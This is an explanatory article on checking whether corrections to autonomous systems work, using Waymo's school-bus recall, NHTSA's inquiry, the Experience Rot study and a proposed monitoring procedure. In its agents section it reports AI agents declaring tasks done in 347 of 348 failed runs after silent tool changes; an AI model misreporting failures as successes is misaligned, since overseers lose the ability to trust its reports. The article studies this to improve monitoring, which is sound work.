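The query also does not show that Waymo released the fix untested. Waymo states in the recall report that "successful validation" preceded the release, but does not describe that validation. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked for every relevant test and simulation, with the criteria Waymo had used. Without the answers, an outsider can't tell whether the tests were poor, or were sound but did not include the situations in which the later incidents happened.

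Waymo also installed the fix in increments, but over only 12 days, which is a short time to detect such a rare failure. The whole fleet received 12 citations in about seven weeks, or roughly 1.7 a week. At that rate, a tenth of the fleet would average about 0.3 citations in 12 days even if the fix did nothing, so a stage without citations would have been almost no evidence that it worked. Waymo may have learned more from its own monitoring, which also finds incidents that lead to no citation.

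### What the incident counts can show

The claim that most incidents came after the fix is weaker evidence against the fix than it sounds, because the period after the fix was much longer. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks, from mid-September to mid-November 2025. About 50 weeks then passed before NHTSA opened the query, or roughly 40 without the summer holidays. If NHTSA collected incidents over that whole period and the cars met stopped buses equally often each week, an even split of incidents before and after the fix would mean that the weekly rate had fallen by more than three quarters.

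The number of miles driven only roughly indicates how many school buses Waymo's cars have met. The cars had driven 100 million miles by July 2025, according to NHTSA, and Waymo now counts more than 200 million. But that total includes cars outside the query. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that the query covers almost three quarters of the vehicles Waymo owns. Cars also meet hardly any school buses at night or in July. NHTSA asked Waymo for a better figure, the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus.

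Reporting can change too. Education Week (2026) found that the Austin and Atlanta school districts had reported violations to the police, who issued citations. The Los Angeles district had no documented incidents, and other districts did not reply. Some Austin buses have cameras that film cars passing the stop arm. A district that lacks such cameras or doesn't review the recordings will report fewer violations, even if cars pass its buses just as often.

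The table shows how much these two unknowns matter. It uses invented counts of 20 reported incidents before a fix and 30 after it, with 10,000 bus encounters before the fix.

| Encounters after the fix | Reporting | Rate before, per 1,000 encounters | Rate after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Complete | 2 | 3 | 50% higher |
| 30,000 | Complete | 2 | 1 | 50% lower |
| 30,000 | Half of the earlier incidents, all of the later ones | 4 | 1 | 75% lower |
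| 30,000 | All of the earlier incidents, a third of the later ones | 2 | 3 | 50% higher |

If a fix changes nothing and reporting stays the same, incidents should be split before and after the fix in the same proportion as encounters. If 30,000 of 40,000 encounters came after the fix, 37 or 38 of the 50 incidents should have too. Chance alone would produce 30 or fewer only 1.4% of the time, so under these assumptions the counts would be good evidence that the fix helped. NHTSA's real totals are confidential, according to Bot Mutiny, so outsiders can't do this calculation for Waymo.

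Waymo's reply has the same weakness. At 1.7 citations a week, four school weeks without one would happen by luck only about 0.1% of the time, so something probably changed. But it could have been the cars' behaviour, the places they drive or the habits of the police. The first known incident led to no citation, so incidents could still be happening without citations. Even if the cars have behaved well since March, the fix was complete in November, so a later update may be the reason.

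Incident dates can also be misleading. School Bus Fleet quotes a letter in which the Austin district counted five violations after 5 November 2025, the day Waymo wrote to reassure it. Waymo did not finish installing the fix until 17 November, so some of those cars may have been running the old software. NHTSA therefore asked for the exact software version in each incident.

### Agents that report failures as successes

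Anyone at the bus stop could see Waymo's cars go past, but a software agent may fail with no one watching, and its own report can be worthless.

In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied agents whose tools changed without notice. They built a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differed in one detail. For example, one version of the calendar stored a meeting's participants in a field called "attendees" and the other in "guests". An agent completed a task successfully, then attempted a similar one on either the same version, where its experience was still valid, or the other version. Other agents attempted the second task with no experience.

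The services accepted outdated requests without returning an error. An agent that wrote "attendees" after the change received the usual confirmation, and the calendar stored a meeting with no participants.

| Documentation | No experience | Valid experience | Outdated experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Complete | 88% to 100% | 100% | 26% to 49% |

These success rates are pooled over six models. With incomplete documentation, the agents could read that a priority was a number from 1 to 4, but not whether 1 or 4 was the highest. Experience then helped a lot while it was valid, but after the change, agents with experience did worse than those without it. With complete documentation, the agents could look up the answer, but those with experience did so before their first write in at most 6% of runs. Even when the tool definition they were given listed the new field,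 they succeeded only 49% of the time.

When the agents had complete documentation and outdated experience, they reported the task as done in 347 of 348 failed runs. The service had confirmed the request, so they were not lying in any obvious sense. A team that tracked its agents' own reports would have seen a success rate of nearly 100% both before and after the change.

Telling the agents about the update barely helped. An instruction to read the documentation helped only if it appeared next to the user's request and the documentation contained the answer. Reading back the stored result after writing it was effective, but it took more than twice as many model calls.

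The experiment exaggerates the danger for services that reject bad requests, because Xu and colleagues deliberately made every change silent. But a study they cite supports this choice. It found that in real software interfaces, 44 of 61 rules that existed only in prose failed silently, compared with none of 111 rules that a machine could check. Several of the six models are also small, fast versions, and stronger models may check more often.

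The result matters because a true correction can go out of date. If the technician fits different wheels next year and forgets the note, the robot will keep using the old stopping distance, supported by a long record of successful crossings.

### A monitoring procedure

These two cases suggest a procedure with four steps:

1. Before the agent acts, record the outcome it predicts, the version of the correction it uses, and whether the correction changed its choice.
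2. After it acts, read the actual outcome from the environment, not from the agent's report.
3. Compare the rate of misses with a baseline, counting misses per opportunity and not per week.
4. Withdraw the correction if the misses cross a threshold that the team set before release.

The last step extends the stop conditions of a staged release to ordinary use.

In the robot's brake tests, stops from 2 m/s averaged 1.25 m, with a standard deviation of 0.05 m. If the robot now makes one such stop every morning in an empty aisle and the team averages every four stops, each average has a standard deviation of 0.05/√4 = 0.025 m. The team sets the threshold three standard deviations above the expected value, so it withdraws the note when an average exceeds 1.325 m.

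If nothing has changed, about one group of four stops in 740 triggers a false alarm. If wear raises the average stopping distance to 1.35 m, each group has an 84% chance of exceeding the threshold. Even then, fewer than one stop in 700 would exceed the safe limit of 1.5 m, so the alarm comes while crossing is still safe. The calculation treats the average from ten brake tests as exact, but it is only an estimate, so the team should update it after the first few weeks.

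Software agents' tasks more often end in plain success or failure. Suppose 2% of urgent orders ended without a valid dock reservation before the scheduling agent learned the lesson about the loading dock. At that rate, the team expects ten failures in 500 urgent orders. If it withdraws the lesson at 16 or more failures, the chance of a false alarm is just under 5%. The team would withdraw the lesson about 85% of the time if the true failure rate were 4%, but less than half the time if it were 3%. A team that repeatedly checks new batches should use a sequential test, as during the release.

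A baseline from last year may be out of date, so the team can instead let the agent use the old behaviour in a small random share of cases, say 5%, for as long as the correction is in use. The season, customers and reporting habits are then the same for both groups, whereas they differed between Waymo's counts before and after the fix. This is acceptable only if the old behaviour is safe, which rules out leaving faulty software on some cars to get a better comparison.

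Reading back every result may be impractical, but a random sample is enough to catch widespread failures. If a silent change makes 77% of tasks fail, as outdated experience did with incomplete documentation, checking one task in ten reveals the first failure after about 13 tasks on average. If only 1% of tasks fail, it takes about 1,000 tasks. Irreversible actions should be checked every time. A simple program can often do this without extra model calls by comparing the stored meeting with the user's request.

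### Finding the fault

A miss can occur even when the correction is true. Suppose the robot brakes from 2 m/s and the logged stopping distance is 1.62 m. That miss has at least four possible explanations, and each requires a different repair.

| Explanation | What the log would probably show | Check that separates it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| The correction is false | Misses from the first use onwards | Repeat the stop under the conditions stated in the note, and it is still too long |
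| The environment has changed | Good predictions up to some date or place, then misses | Repeat the stop under the old conditions, and it matches the note again |
| The measurement is bad | A jump after a sensor repair, or two sensors that disagree | Measure the same stop with a tape |
| The planner is at fault | A stop as short as predicted, but too late or in the wrong place | Give the planner the correct facts, and it makes the same choice |

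The tape measure should come first because it is quick and the other checks rely on the sensor. Suppose it confirms the 1.62 m stop, which happened beside the dock door where rain blows in, and a repeat on dry concrete gives 1.25 m. The note is then true but incomplete. Adding "dry floor only" would slow the robot only where the floor is wet, whereas changing the note's number to 1.62 m would slow it everywhere.

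More complicated agents need a finer division. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey published in October, distinguishes six stages in which an error can arise: observations, the agent's picture of the current state, predictions, planning, the execution of actions, and learning from feedback. An error can pass through several of them before it does harm. In the survey's example, a robot loses track of a hidden obstacle and predicts a clear path. The planner chooses that path, which is dangerous but reasonable given the prediction, and a delay in execution leaves too little time to stop.

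An engineer can look for the source of a failure by replaying the logged decision and correcting one stage at a time. If the robot stays safe once it has the obstacle's true position, the repair should start with the stage that estimates that position. If it still drives into the obstacle, the fault is in a later stage. Sometimes either of two changes would have prevented the accident, so no single stage is to blame. Wang, Zhang and colleagues treat attribution as unresolved for some of the 163 works they cite.

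The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, gives a preliminary account of one of the incidents after Waymo's fix in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026 in Austin, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. The car then prompted a remote human assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

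In this case, a person had just wrongly told the car that the bus had no active signals. By Waymo's description, the November fix stops a car from putting the need to get out of a bus's way above the need to stay put. That rule could work perfectly and still not prevent this incident, because the car had been given the wrong information. The incident is therefore not evidence that the fix failed, though it does reflect a fault in the whole system, including the decision to let the car rely on one person's answer. NHTSA has to establish in its query, among other things, how many of the later incidents were like this.

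Waymo traced the fault to its new predictions, but the rule it describes as the fix acts later, in planning. That can be a sound choice, since the rule protects children from any wrong prediction of this type. But if the predictions stayed wrong, they could cause trouble elsewhere. Waymo's report mentions other improvements in the same release but doesn't specify them.

Song and Cai (2026), in *Repair the Core, Not the Symptom*, study this problem in language-model agents that make long chains of decisions. Repairing the most visible error may leave its cause in place, but having a language model re-examine the whole chain takes more tokens as the chain grows. Their method, ReCore, models how errors spread from one decision to the next and shows the language model only the small connected group of decisions whose correction would reduce the spread the most. On artificial chains and on Who&When,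 a benchmark for locating faults, it matched the recovery achieved with the full chain and used up to 7.4 times fewer tokens per successful repair. Much of the evidence comes from artificial chains, but the principle also applies to the robot. If it nearly hits a shelf because its stopping distance is wrong everywhere, lowering its speed at that one shelf leaves the cause in place.

### What withdrawal can and cannot undo

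A team should limit the damage without waiting for a full diagnosis. It can withdraw the wheel note just by deleting it. Waymo's case was harder, and some cars kept running the faulty software until eight weeks after the first known incident. Waymo wrote a new fix instead of restoring the software from before 20 August. Restoring it might also have removed other improvements.

Restricting where an agent works is another way to limit the damage. The Austin district wanted Waymo to stop operating around schools while children arrive and leave, and Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it had done so or planned to. The 12 January incident happened at 7:55 a.m., so Waymo had not stopped completely. But in a 2026 recall over closed construction zones on freeways, according to NHTSA, Waymo restricted freeway driving while it was still developing the remedy. The evidence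 better supports restricting operation before a remedy is ready when a failure could kill someone and nobody yet knows the cause.

Neither approach reverses what has already happened. Injuries are the obvious example, but software errors also do harm that is harder to notice. If a calendar agent wrote to the wrong field for a week, fixing the agent does not add the missing participants to that week's meetings, and the users still believe their guests have invitations. The team should be able to use the monitoring log to list every action that relied on the correction, so that someone can repair the records and tell the people affected.

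The correction can also survive in places the team didn't think of. An agent may have written new notes that depend on it, or another agent may have copied it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out that a policy trained inside a world model keeps what it learned there, even if it never consults the model again. Deleting the note from the model doesn't change that policy, so someone has to retrain it. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, a single earlier call in the conversation was often enough to make an agent repeat an outdated field name, even without the old documentation. The team has to remove or mark these traces as well, and then test whether the agent still acts as if the correction were true.

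Returning to the old behaviour also doesn't restore the old environment. The robot's earlier instructions gave a stopping distance of 2.0 m, measured on the old wheels. If the new wheels brake worse than stated in the note, the team can't assume that 2.0 m is safe and has to treat it as another correction that nobody has tested on this floor.
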